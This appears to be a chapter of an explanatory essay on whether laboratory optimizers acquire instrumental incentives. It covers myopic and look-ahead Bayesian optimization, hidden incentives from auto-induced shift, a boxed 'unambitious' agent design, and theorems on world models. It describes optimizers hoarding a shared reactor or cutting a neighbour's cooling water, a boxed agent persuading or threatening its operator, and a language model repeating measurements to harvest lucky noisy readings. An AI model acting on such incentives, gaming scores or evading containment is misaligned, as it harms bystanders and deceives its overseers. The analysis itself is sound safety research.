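A gambler in a bandit problem does accumulate knowledge of which machines pay. The calculations so far left this out because they assumed that the decision-maker already knows all the rewards. Turner and colleagues relax a similar assumption in an appendix. They measure what an agent can achieve with the best plan it knows about, and find that this rises as the agent learns about its environment, even though the environment stays the same.

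In the three-recipe reactor, each measurement raises the algorithm's average reward, but by less than the one before. With no measurements, the algorithm can only guess, and its average reward is 1/2. If it has measured one recipe, it can keep that recipe when its reward is above 1/2 and otherwise switch to an untested one, which raises the average to 5/8. With two measurements the average is 17/24, and with all three it is 3/4. The successive gains are therefore 1/8, 1/12 and 1/24.

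More information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off if acquiring it uses up no resources, since she can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in the 1960s, and Tarsney uses a closely related argument to show that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. In that sense, even a bandit problem gives an algorithm a reason to seek one kind of power. But the reactor doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because each measurement uses up one of the 40 experiments.

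Most optimizers don't plan beyond the next experiment. Expected improvement scores each recipe as if the next experiment were the last, so the score leaves out the value of what a result would reveal about later choices. An acquisition function that counts only the immediate result is called myopic. As *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, a campaign usually has more than one experiment left, so a myopic rule is "leaving something behind".

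Suppose two experiments remain and the best yield so far is 71. One of four untested recipes gives 81, the other three give 60, and each of the four is equally likely to be the good one. A fifth recipe can't give more than 65, but its yield reveals which of the four is good. Expected improvement scores each of the four at 2.5, a quarter of the possible gain of 10, and the fifth at zero.

A two-step rule adds the average value of the best follow-up:

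value of x = EI(x) + average over results of x of [highest EI in the next round]

For the fifth recipe this is 0 + 10, because the next experiment is certain to gain 10. For each of the four it is 2.5 + 2.5. The second 2.5 is the three-quarters chance that the first attempt fails, multiplied by the expected improvement of 3.33 from trying any of the remaining three. The two-step rule therefore selects the fifth recipe, which has no chance of beating the record, purely for the information it provides. This is the closest the loop comes to pursuing a means to an end.

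Researchers have found the same difference in less contrived problems. *Lookahead Acquisition Functions for Finite-Horizon Time-Dependent Bayesian Optimization* (2021) studies functions that change over time. In its example, a two-step rule chooses a different measurement from expected improvement and gives a better prediction of where the maximum will be at the deadline.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 recipes and ten possible results for each, a two-step rule must calculate about a billion scores, and each further step multiplies the work by 100,000. Approximations can reduce the work, but *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that the calculation is often intractable even for two steps, and that laboratories widely use myopic rules because they are practical.

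A look-ahead rule also changes the mathematical description of the loop. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) treats the data collected so far as the state, which each experiment changes permanently. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, also describes self-driving laboratories as Markov decision processes, in which the algorithm can't observe the true chemistry and has to maintain probabilities for it. The loop is therefore a bandit if the state includes only the reactor's physical condition, but a Markov decision process once it includes what the algorithm has learned. The proof that all recipes lead to equally good positions covers only the physical condition, since some experiments teach the algorithm more than others.

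Li's formula for choosing an experiment has separate terms for the expected information and the expected usefulness of the result, and it subtracts penalties for cost and risk. The risk penalty is useful because a search for information favors untried recipes, some of which may be dangerous.

Money can carry over too, if experiments differ in price. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) studies campaigns in which the algorithm has a total budget and learns what experiments cost as it runs them. In its example, a rule that looks ahead gets close to the best point after two experiments, while a rule that doesn't look ahead has not yet found it. Such a campaign is no longer a pure bandit, because an expensive experiment rules out others later. The algorithm therefore has a reason to save money, but it has no way to raise any because every permitted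 experiment spends some.

Information is different because the loop can gain more of it, but only by running permitted recipes. A notebook in the group next door might already contain the best recipe, and a second detector might correct a faulty reading. Both would be more useful to the loop than another run, and a better look-ahead rule would make fuller use of either. But an algorithm that outputs four settings can't open the notebook or order the detector. If the chemist gave it a way to search the department's files, it would also have a reason to seek other people's data.

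## What changes when one experiment affects the next

The reactor counted as a bandit problem on the assumption that a rinse returns the tube to the same condition after every recipe. In many laboratories, something physical does carry over from one experiment to the next:

- Solid catalysts lose activity. In *Chitin-Derived Nanocatalysts for Reductive Amination Reactions*, chemists ran a flow reaction for two and a half hours and saw signs of a slight loss after the first 90 minutes. Washing the catalyst with methanol at 100 °C for 45 minutes restored it. *Activated Borane* describes two catalysts that lost activity in a flow reactor, one of them after about two hours.
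- Enzymes can wear out too. The reactor in *Autonomous optimisation of biocatalytic reactions* pumps every mixture through a packed bed of enzyme, so a recipe that damaged the enzyme would lower later yields until somebody replaced the bed.
- Residue contaminates later runs. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, limit this in a laboratory that mixes food dyes. Their robot takes a new pipette tip for each mixture and puts each mixture in its own well.
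- Instruments drift and reagents age. Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFlow*, grew shells on semiconductor nanocrystals. With a starting solution that they had diluted and used over several weeks, the standard procedure stopped adding material after three cycles. With a solution less than two days old, growth continued for all six.
- Experiments share money, equipment and time. A long run leaves fewer hours for the others in the queue.

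Some of these changes happen whatever the loop does. If a detector loses sensitivity every day, the loop may have a reason to hurry, but no recipe slows the loss. A loop has a reason to choose a recipe for its effect on later experiments only if the choice changes what carries over, as when only some recipes foul the catalyst.

### Protocols with several steps

The bandit description suits a laboratory that mixes a gel, measures its stiffness and starts again with fresh ingredients. As Chen and colleagues explain, the description no longer fits when the result depends on the order of mixing or the curing schedule, because an early step then changes what later steps can achieve. Such a protocol must be modeled as a Markov decision process, or a partially observable one if conditions that the instruments can't measure also matter.

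Bayesian optimization can be adapted to some of these cases. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers equipment whose current setting limits the next one. If the reactor could change temperature by only 10 °C between runs, getting from 60 to 150 °C would take nine runs, and the loop would have to plan a route through mediocre recipes. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends Bayesian optimization to workflows with several stages, so the algorithm can use measurements taken partway through an experiment.

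AlphaFlow uses reinforcement learning, which can account for rewards that arrive several steps later. Each experiment takes place in a single 10-microlitre droplet. The algorithm adds up to 20 doses to it, choosing one of four liquids each time, which gives about a trillion possible sequences. Before each dose, it simulates sequences four steps ahead, using one model to predict the reward and another to predict whether a step will ruin the droplet.

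Planning mattered because the volume and timing of the first dose had almost no effect on the immediate reward but determined whether the droplet would still be usable two or three doses later. At some steps, the algorithm let one measure of quality fall temporarily because this led to a higher value later. The sequence it found produced particles with a photoluminescence intensity 450 percent higher than that of particles from the conventional sequence.

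AlphaFlow also benefited from avoiding doses that would rule out later ones, since a ruined droplet ends the experiment. When Volk and colleagues tried every combination of the first three doses, 45 percent of the combinations ruined the droplet. But they also trained the reward model to expect a fixed penalty for ruined droplets, so the algorithm's tendency to avoid them may not come from planning alone.

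Rewards are harder to design when steps interact. Volk and colleagues considered rewarding the rate at which the particles improved, but an early drop in quality made the later improvement look steeper, so the algorithm could get a higher reward by damaging the particles first. They changed the formula so that it counted only improvements. A one-shot yield objective doesn't have this problem, because a bad run can't make the next one score higher.

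AlphaFlow does not plan beyond the current droplet. Each experiment starts with a new droplet, and the system can wash its tubing automatically. A laboratory can therefore need a Markov decision process to plan the steps within each experiment, even when choosing the next experiment is close to a bandit problem.

### A recipe that cleans the tube

Suppose the flow reactor's best recipe leaves a film in the tube that an ordinary rinse doesn't remove, and the film lowers the next yield by 10 points. A hotter version of the recipe yields 3 points less but dissolves the film. The yield now depends on the previous recipe as well as the current one:

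| Previous recipe | Yield of ordinary recipe now | Yield of cleaning recipe now |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 62 |
| Cleaning | 75 | 72 |

The ordinary recipe always gives 3 points more than the cleaning recipe in the current run. But a loop that repeats the ordinary recipe gets 65 from the second run onwards, while one that repeats the cleaning recipe gets 72 every time. If the chemist wants the highest average yield, cleaning is worthwhile. If she wants only the best single result, the loop should clean once and then run the ordinary recipe, which gives 75.

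She would probably be glad if the loop discovered this, but the same pattern could also reward behavior she would dislike. Suppose another group uses the tube whenever it is free, and their reactions foul it. The loop could then raise its later yields by choosing long residence times, which keep the tube occupied and the other group out. It would be holding on to a shared resource using only the four permitted settings.

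### Absent, hidden and revealed incentives

Whether a loop would learn to do this depends on its algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. Such an incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed to one that would. A learner may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data.

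If a technician scrubs the tube after every run, no algorithm has an incentive to clean it. If the film stays and the algorithm counts only the next yield, the incentive is present but normally hidden. After a software upgrade, the new algorithm may respond to that incentive even though the old one didn't and the objective and equipment are the same.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a very small simulated problem. In each round, a learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose in the previous round:

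| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The researchers set the discount rate to zero, so only the immediate reward should count. A learner passes the test if it defects, because this shows that the incentive to raise the next reward has stayed hidden.

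Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed, but adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward, but large populations with short intervals often ended up cooperating.

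One reason is that the selection step uses results from a longer period than the learners do. But cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the procedure copies it. Two rounds later, the defector and its copy both earn −1/2 while the others still earn 0, so the procedure starts replacing the defectors.

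Q-learning also failed, without any selection between learners. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount rate of zero, which gives future rewards no weight, it still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so defecting would have the higher estimate. But a learner that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, which gives −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which gives 0. Its estimate for cooperating can then be at least as high as its estimate for defecting.

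In a larger set of 30 runs, this failure occurred 10 times, and only when the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting twice and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Where the failure occurred, training for 50,000 steps didn't fix it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Showing an article increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who like what they see return more often. The recommender can therefore improve its score by making its audience easier to predict. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only at accuracies above 60 percent, and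 less change at low accuracy.

The simulation includes these effects on users by design, so it can't show how large they are on a real news site. The threshold is still a reason for caution when testing a laboratory optimizer, because a weak early version may not exploit an incentive that a better version does.

### Which optimizers would learn to clean

None of these experiments involved a laboratory, but the same reasoning applies to the reactor if the film survives an ordinary rinse.

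A standard Bayesian optimizer would not choose the cleaning recipe to benefit the run after it. Expected improvement considers only the result of the recipe being chosen, and the surrogate has no input for the previous recipe. Looking two experiments ahead wouldn't help by itself, because without that input the surrogate predicts the same yield whether the tube is clean or dirty.

The optimizer could still come to favor cleaning for the same reason that Q-learning came to cooperate. If each recipe follows a clean run half the time, the ordinary recipe averages 70 and the cleaning recipe 67. But a loop that tests similar recipes in succession will mostly measure the ordinary recipe at 65 and the cleaning recipe at 72, so the surrogate will predict a higher yield for cleaning. A chemist can reduce this effect by mixing up the order of the runs. She can also add the previous recipe to the surrogate's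 inputs, so that a myopic rule correctly prefers the ordinary recipe every time.

Tuning the optimizer across campaigns is more likely to reveal the incentive. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 versions of its optimizer, each in its own reactor. After each campaign, it discards the four versions with the lowest average yields and copies the four best. A version that happens to favor the cleaning recipe averages 72, and one that favors the ordinary recipe averages about 65. The laboratory will therefore keep the versions that favor cleaning, even if nobody has noticed the film and every version still scores one experiment at a time.

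The size of this effect depends on what the tuning can change. Population-based training copies everything a learner has learned, which gives it more control than a procedure that adjusts only a few settings. If the laboratory tunes only the weight on uncertainty, there may be no version that reliably cleans. Reusing data from earlier campaigns is different from selecting optimizers by their scores. *Self-Optimizing Flow Reactors Get a Boost by Multitasking* (Williams and Kappe, 2023) discusses an optimizer that learns from existing data on other reactions. This gives it a better starting model without rewarding any version for what it does to the equipment.

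Reinforcement learning would find the cleaning recipe most directly if it had enough data and its reward covered several runs in the same tube. A reward that covers only one run, as AlphaFlow's covers only one droplet, would not count the benefit to the next run.

Language models are harder to classify. Qin and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 choose dye mixtures in a single conversation that spanned a campaign of 48 mixtures. The model wrote its own analysis code, checked for drift and sometimes gave recent results more weight. It matched three target colors after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. A Bayesian optimizer needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third.

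Fresh tips and separate wells left little carry-over for the model to exploit. In the reactor, a model like this could detect that yields depend on the previous recipe and add that to its analysis, which a fixed Gaussian process can't do. Asking it to maximize the next yield would then not hide the carry-over from it, and the chemist would be relying on it to follow that instruction.

### Rotating optimizers among reactors

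The simplest way to restore one-shot conditions is to remove whatever carries over between runs. A 45-minute wash after each run, like the one that restored the chitin-derived catalyst, would add about 29 hours to a campaign of 40 experiments. If the wash works, it removes the incentive to clean, whichever algorithm is used.

Krueger and colleagues propose an alternative called context swapping, which leaves the carry-over in place but gives its benefits to a different learner. Several learners work in parallel in copies of the environment and move to another copy after each step. With five reactors, an optimizer that runs the cleaning recipe loses 3 points, and the next optimizer to use that reactor gains 10. Selection by score then disadvantages the optimizer that ran the cleaning recipe.

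In the cooperation test, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners. It also prevented the Q-learning failure in every run. Swapping worked least well in small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. It barely affected how much the users changed under population-based training, and it made learning harder when that training was not used. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies had become so different that the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. Reactors could also become different if one has an older catalyst or a less accurate heater.

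The method also requires that the copies don't affect one another, so they can't share a catalyst bottle that might run out. There must be at least as many reactors as runs between selection steps, so that no learner returns to a reactor before the next selection. A laboratory that compares optimizers after 40-run campaigns would need 40 reactors. Fewer would be enough if a film affects only the next run, but not if a catalyst bed wears out over weeks. If the laboratory scores all the optimizers on their combined yield, the incentive returns, because the 10 points count no matter which optimizer receives them.

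### A boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design for a far more capable agent. The agent can plan over many steps, but all its rewards are settled before it can affect the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. The agent maximizes only the total reward for the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero.

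The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final. A plan to gain money or power outside would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. During some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent learns from these to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. It relies on the mentor less over time.

One episode could cover a whole reactor campaign. The instrument would score the yields, and nobody outside would see the results until the campaign ended. The agent could still run a cleaning recipe on Tuesday to improve Wednesday's yield, but it would gain nothing from impressing the chemist so that she buys a new lamp for the next campaign.

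It would also have no reason to leave the equipment in good condition. If a recipe that ruins the tube gives the best yield, the last run is the ideal time to use it. As Krueger and colleagues point out, removing an incentive to change something doesn't create an incentive to preserve it.

A real laboratory is also hard to seal, because it vents fumes, draws on shared supplies and needs technicians to refill bottles. Ending the episode at each visit would make campaigns short, but letting it continue would allow the agent to affect people while it could still earn rewards. Even in the original design, the agent loses its remaining reward if the operator leaves early, so it has an incentive to keep the operator in the room. An optimizer that outputs four settings could do little to keep the operator there, but an agent that writes text could try persuasion.

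Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might give the operator a convincing answer instead of a correct one, or threaten harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator recognizes which actions would carry out the threat, but Cohen and colleagues also accept that a person could act for the agent unknowingly.

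The formal guarantee is also limited. With a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired, the agent eventually stops having any reason to influence the outside world, but the proof doesn't establish how soon. The proof also assumes that the computer is secure, that the agent's possible models include the true one, and that models in which outside events affect the current rewards need more memory. The algorithm can't be run in practice because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

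Anyone building a practical version would have to approximate it, probably by training. The experiments with population-based training show how that could go wrong. If developers train many copies and keep those with the highest scores over many episodes, they may select agents that sacrifice reward in one episode to gain more in the next, even though each agent's own objective ends when the door opens.

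## What the optimizer's model of the world leaves out

The boxed agent needs a sealed room because its model can cover the whole world, including the operator and everything outside the room. The reactor's surrogate model only maps four settings to a predicted yield and a standard deviation. It has no variable for the technician, the catalyst budget, the building, the group next door or the optimizer itself. Given the same data, expected improvement scores a recipe the same on run 5 as on run 40, so deciding to end the campaign early doesn't change the calculation.

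A much larger model can leave out the same things. Adam's model covered yeast metabolism but not the robot arms, the plate readers or the people who looked after them.

### Planning requires a represented effect

An optimizer that plans predicts the result of each available action and picks the one whose predicted result scores highest. Suppose two recipes have the same predicted yield and the same uncertainty, but one gives off a smell that would make the technician put off maintenance. Both get the same score, because the score depends only on the prediction. The optimizer may still run the smelly recipe, but the delay can't be the reason.

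A small model of the world limits the effects the optimizer can aim for. This protection is separate from that of a short list of outputs, which limits the effects the optimizer can cause.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the protection in their own design depends on what the agent's model contains, even where the model is wrong. A plan to gain power outside the sealed room is useless, but the agent plans with a learned model that might imply otherwise. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator typed, while in another it is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the past data equally well. An agent that used the second model might try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number.

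To make the second kind of model less probable from the start, they multiply each model's starting probability by a factor β for every cell of memory it needs to work out what happens during an episode. If β is 1/2, needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting probability by a factor of about a thousand. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells, so a strong enough penalty should favor it. Their evidence that tracking the outside world takes extra memory is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

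This argument isn't needed for the reactor. The chemist fixed the surrogate's inputs and outputs before the campaign, so no measurement can turn the surrogate into a model of the computer's memory.

### A rich model with the same four settings

To see how much the small model contributes, suppose the chemist replaces it with one that covers suppliers, staff and computers, but still lets the optimizer output only four settings.

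Qin and colleagues came close to running this test in their dye experiments. Claude Opus 5 ran its analysis code on an isolated computer, and only its choice of volumes for four liquids reached the robot. The researchers withheld much of what the model could have used. The prompt labeled the inputs x and the outputs y without mentioning dyes, and the isolation kept the model from reading data from earlier campaigns.

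Late in each campaign, the language model attributed most of the remaining error to measurement noise. It then repeatedly tested nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from a lucky reading. In one campaign it simulated how best to do this, but the error didn't fall.

The same strategy could work in the reactor. If a recipe has a true yield of 70 and the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 2, the highest of ten repeat readings will be about 73 on average. Repeating the recipe therefore raises the recorded yield without changing the chemistry. This does little harm beyond wasting material, but it requires a richer model, one that represents how the reading can differ from the true value.

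An optimizer whose model covered the staff might predict that a technician will replace a blocked tube, and then block the tube on purpose because new tubes give better yields. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 recipes block the tube and each repair costs $500. An optimizer that picks recipes at random causes an average of $1 of damage per run, while one that blocks the tube deliberately causes $500. The limit from the reachability argument is $500 in both cases. Expected harm can therefore rise to the limit with a richer model but not past it, provided that the limit allows for anything the model might reveal about the equipment, such as which valve is stuck.

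### The same surrogate with more outputs

Now suppose the chemist keeps the Gaussian process but adds a fifth entry to each recipe instead, the number of bottles of catalyst to order, from zero to nine. The surrogate doesn't take this number as an input, so all ten values get the same score and the program has to break the tie. If it takes the lowest value, it never orders anything. If it picks at random, it orders 180 bottles on average over 40 runs, which would be an expensive accident rather than the result of a plan.

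An engineer who adds a control output would normally add it to the surrogate's inputs, so that the optimizer can learn to use it. Suppose the new output controls a valve on the branch that supplies cooling water to the group next door. Closing the valve steadies the reactor's temperature and raises its yield by 3 points. With a random error of 2 points per run, ten runs with the valve open and ten with it closed would show a difference of more than three standard errors. The loop would then keep the neighbours' water off without accounting for the effect on them, because its model contains only the valve position and the yield.

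So the argument from planning has a gap. An optimizer can't choose an action for an effect it doesn't represent, but it does represent the action's effect on yield, whatever causes it. Trial and error can exploit a mechanism that appears in no model, as it did with the evolved radio. Selection between optimizers can do the same, because it only compares scores.

A small model does prevent plans that produce a benefit only after every step succeeds. Suppose that getting extra catalyst takes four steps with ten options at each, and only one of the 10,000 possible sequences works. No single step changes the yield, so the optimizer can't learn from partial success. If each attempt uses one experiment, 40 different attempts have a 0.4 percent chance of finding the right sequence. A language model trained on text about purchasing systems might find it on the first try, so the two changes are much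 more dangerous together than either is alone.

### Hazards that the model omits

If the surrogate model has no variable for pressure, the optimizer has no basis for avoiding recipes that would burst a tube. It scores them the same as any other recipe with the same predicted yield and uncertainty. Leaving out pressure therefore prevents the optimizer from planning this kind of harm but still allows it to happen by accident.

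The chemist can add pressure to the optimizer's model as a constraint. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* that whether a measured outcome serves as an objective or a constraint is a modeling choice, not a property of the experiment. She could fit a second Gaussian process to the pressure and multiply each recipe's expected improvement by the probability that the pressure stays under 10 bar. In the earlier example, candidate B scored 1.98 and candidate A scored 0.40. If the predicted pressure for B is 12 bar with a standard deviation of 1, that probability is about 2 percent and B's score falls to about 0.05. The loop then runs A, provided that A's predicted pressure is safely low.

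Giving the optimizer a model of pressure makes the reactor less prone to accidents. It barely affects what the optimizer can plan, because the model contains nothing about technicians or suppliers. The main drawback is that someone who reversed the objective could use the same model to burst the reactor's tube sooner.

To avoid a hazard, an optimizer must represent it in its model and also account for it in its objective or a constraint. For example, a language model may predict that a recipe forms an explosive. If the score is the yield, and the product is likely to explode only in storage, that prediction doesn't affect the score.

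A rich model can still catch problems that a narrow one would miss. *La Agente Óptima* describes a language-model agent that supervised a Bayesian optimization campaign with a target contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface, of 65 ± 1 degrees. Partway through, the agent identified and corrected a measurement failure, and the best result improved from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees. A fixed optimizer would have kept fitting its model to the faulty readings. The agent then inferred that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target and recommended a different formulation. The recommendation was correct and useful, but in making it the agent was also asking to change the set of possible experiments, which a Gaussian process could not have done.

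### Whether capable agents need world models

Keeping an optimizer's model of the world small is a lasting protection only if the optimizer can be useful without a large one. Two theorems about AI agents in general give conditions under which a useful agent needs a large model.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that learns what has changed in its environment and must respond well without retraining. They prove that if the agent comes close to the best possible score after every such change, an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score can be recovered from its choices. The model is more accurate the closer the agent comes to the best possible score.

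The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent labels batches of a chemical "pure" or "impure" and earns a point for each correct label. To recover q, the probability that an ordinary batch is pure, we tell the agent there is a probability p that a technician has spoiled this batch. The label "pure" is then correct with probability (1 − p) × q, so the best label changes when this falls below one half. If an optimal agent switches at p = 0.375, q must be 0.8.

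The theorem requires good performance under a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. It also applies only to decisions that don't affect the score through the environment, such as labelling a batch. This excludes running a recipe, which affects the yield through the chemistry in the tube, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions like this one.

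The reactor's optimizer doesn't meet the main condition in any case, because it adapts by running more experiments. If the heater begins to run 20 °C too hot, the old data become misleading and the loop has to test recipes again. Richens and Everitt contrast this kind of relearning with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor has to make good decisions at once, without trying random ones first. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the opposite case of a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. A device that kept working after somebody rewired them would need a world model.

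For laboratories, the theorem implies a risk in asking for too much flexibility. A chemist might want an optimizer that adjusts immediately when she reports a new supplier, a worn pump or a different technician. To do this well for every such change, the optimizer would have to contain a model of how suppliers, pumps and technicians affect the yield, and the original reactor was safe partly because its optimizer had no such model.

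The second theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept a goal as an input, such as "reach state A, then state B". The number of steps in the goal is its depth, n. Suppose that for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the agent can estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment with an error of at most

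√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit.

The queries are either-or goals. Suppose a hot recipe leaves residue in the tube 30 percent of the time. We ask the agent to run the recipe 100 times and get residue either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. As we raise k from zero, an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 30, and this switching point reveals the probability of residue.

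The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. A reactor that can break permanently violates the last assumption. Meeting these assumptions exactly may matter less in practice. In experiments with a simulated environment of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and don't observe the full state.

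Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of a one-step optimizer, which must meet every goal immediately after its first action, put no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even when those choices are optimal. Roughly, such a choice shows only that one action is more likely to work than another, whether the probabilities are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10 percent. The reactor's optimizer is even further from the theorem's conditions because it has one objective instead of a range of goals, and because a bandit's physical state never changes.

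Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches the same conclusion about one-step goals using average performance instead of the worst case. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. For example, maximizing a yield that depends only on four settings doesn't test whether the optimizer knows anything about technicians. Knowledge of a film that builds up in the tube is tested if the score covers the whole campaign.

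Even then, the required knowledge may be small. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy for one fixed reward carries n × log₂(m) bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. A real reactor doesn't meet that assumption, but as a rough analogy, the optimal policy for a reactor with a clean state, a fouled state and 10,000 recipes would carry 26.6 bits, just enough to specify the best recipe for each state.

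All these results concern the model of the world a task requires, but an agent may have a far larger one. Claude Opus 5, for example, contained a lot of information about laboratories before it chose its first dye mixture. A one-step objective is therefore not evidence that the optimizer's model is small.

### Prior knowledge from language models

Many recent optimizers add chemical knowledge from a language model to the Gaussian process's assumptions. The effect on planning depends on which part of the loop the language model takes over.

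*Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) uses a language model to turn the text of the reaction conditions into a list of numbers, from which a Gaussian process predicts each objective. The Gaussian process gets richer inputs this way, but it still predicts only the objectives, so the optimizer can't plan for anything else.

The language model can also make the predictions itself. *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (2026) summarizes BO-ICL, a method in which a language model reads how each catalyst is made and tested, then predicts its performance and how uncertain that prediction is. In live experiments on making carbon monoxide, BO-ICL came close to the maximum equilibrium yield within 6 rounds when choosing from 3,700 candidates, and within 10 when choosing from 360,000. The model was trained on much more than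 catalysts, but the loop uses only its predicted results, and a separate formula compares them.

When the language model chooses the experiments, anything it has learned can affect the choice. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared language models with Bayesian optimization on six sets of reactions whose results chemists had already measured. The language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on the five sets with a single objective. Both methods chose from the same fixed list of conditions, so any advantage came from choosing better ones. MacKnight and colleagues still recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous settings, such as the reactor's temperature.

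Prior knowledge can also lead an optimizer to ignore the evidence. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) randomly shuffled the experimental results given to language-model agents. The agents performed just as well as before, so their choices must have come from what they had learned in training. In the dye experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 must have learned from the measurements, because it matched all three targets even though the chemistry was hidden behind x and y and it had little prior knowledge to use.

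A laboratory could use a language model's knowledge without having it choose every experiment. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) compared several arrangements on a set of optimization problems. An agent that chose every trial scored 0.569, and one that could only adjust a Gaussian-process optimizer scored 0.516. An agent that chose the early trials and then handed over to a numerical optimizer scored 0.570. If this holds for chemistry, a chemist could let a language model suggest the first few recipes, then switch to an optimizer that has no way to represent her in its model, without getting worse results.

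Sara, the agent that Brunzema and colleagues built, takes the opposite approach. A language model runs the whole campaign, uses a Gaussian process when needed, and can change the search limits, the objective and the constraints along the way. If Sara ran the reactor, it could edit the 150 °C maximum, so the limit would hold only if the heater's control program enforced it separately.

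## Whether the loop counts as a goal-directed agent

The objective, the actions, the carry-over and the model all limit what the loop pursues or how it can pursue it, but a simpler explanation for its safety would be that it pursues nothing. A kitchen scale needs no safeguard against seeking power, because it has no goals. If a reaction optimizer is just a more complicated formula, it may be safe for the same reason.

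Whether the loop counts as a goal-directed agent depends on the definition of an agent. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions, mostly for AI systems in general, which classify simple cases differently. Applying them to a laboratory also requires deciding what counts as one choice, what counts as a result, and how much the observer knows.

### A goal or an input-output rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Treating a falling stone as an agent doesn't help, because the idea that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict.

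Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. An observer sees what goes into a system and what comes out, and considers two families of description. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Suppose the device descriptions together gave the observed behavior a probability of D, and the agent descriptions gave it a probability of G. If the observer had no preference between the families beforehand, then

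probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

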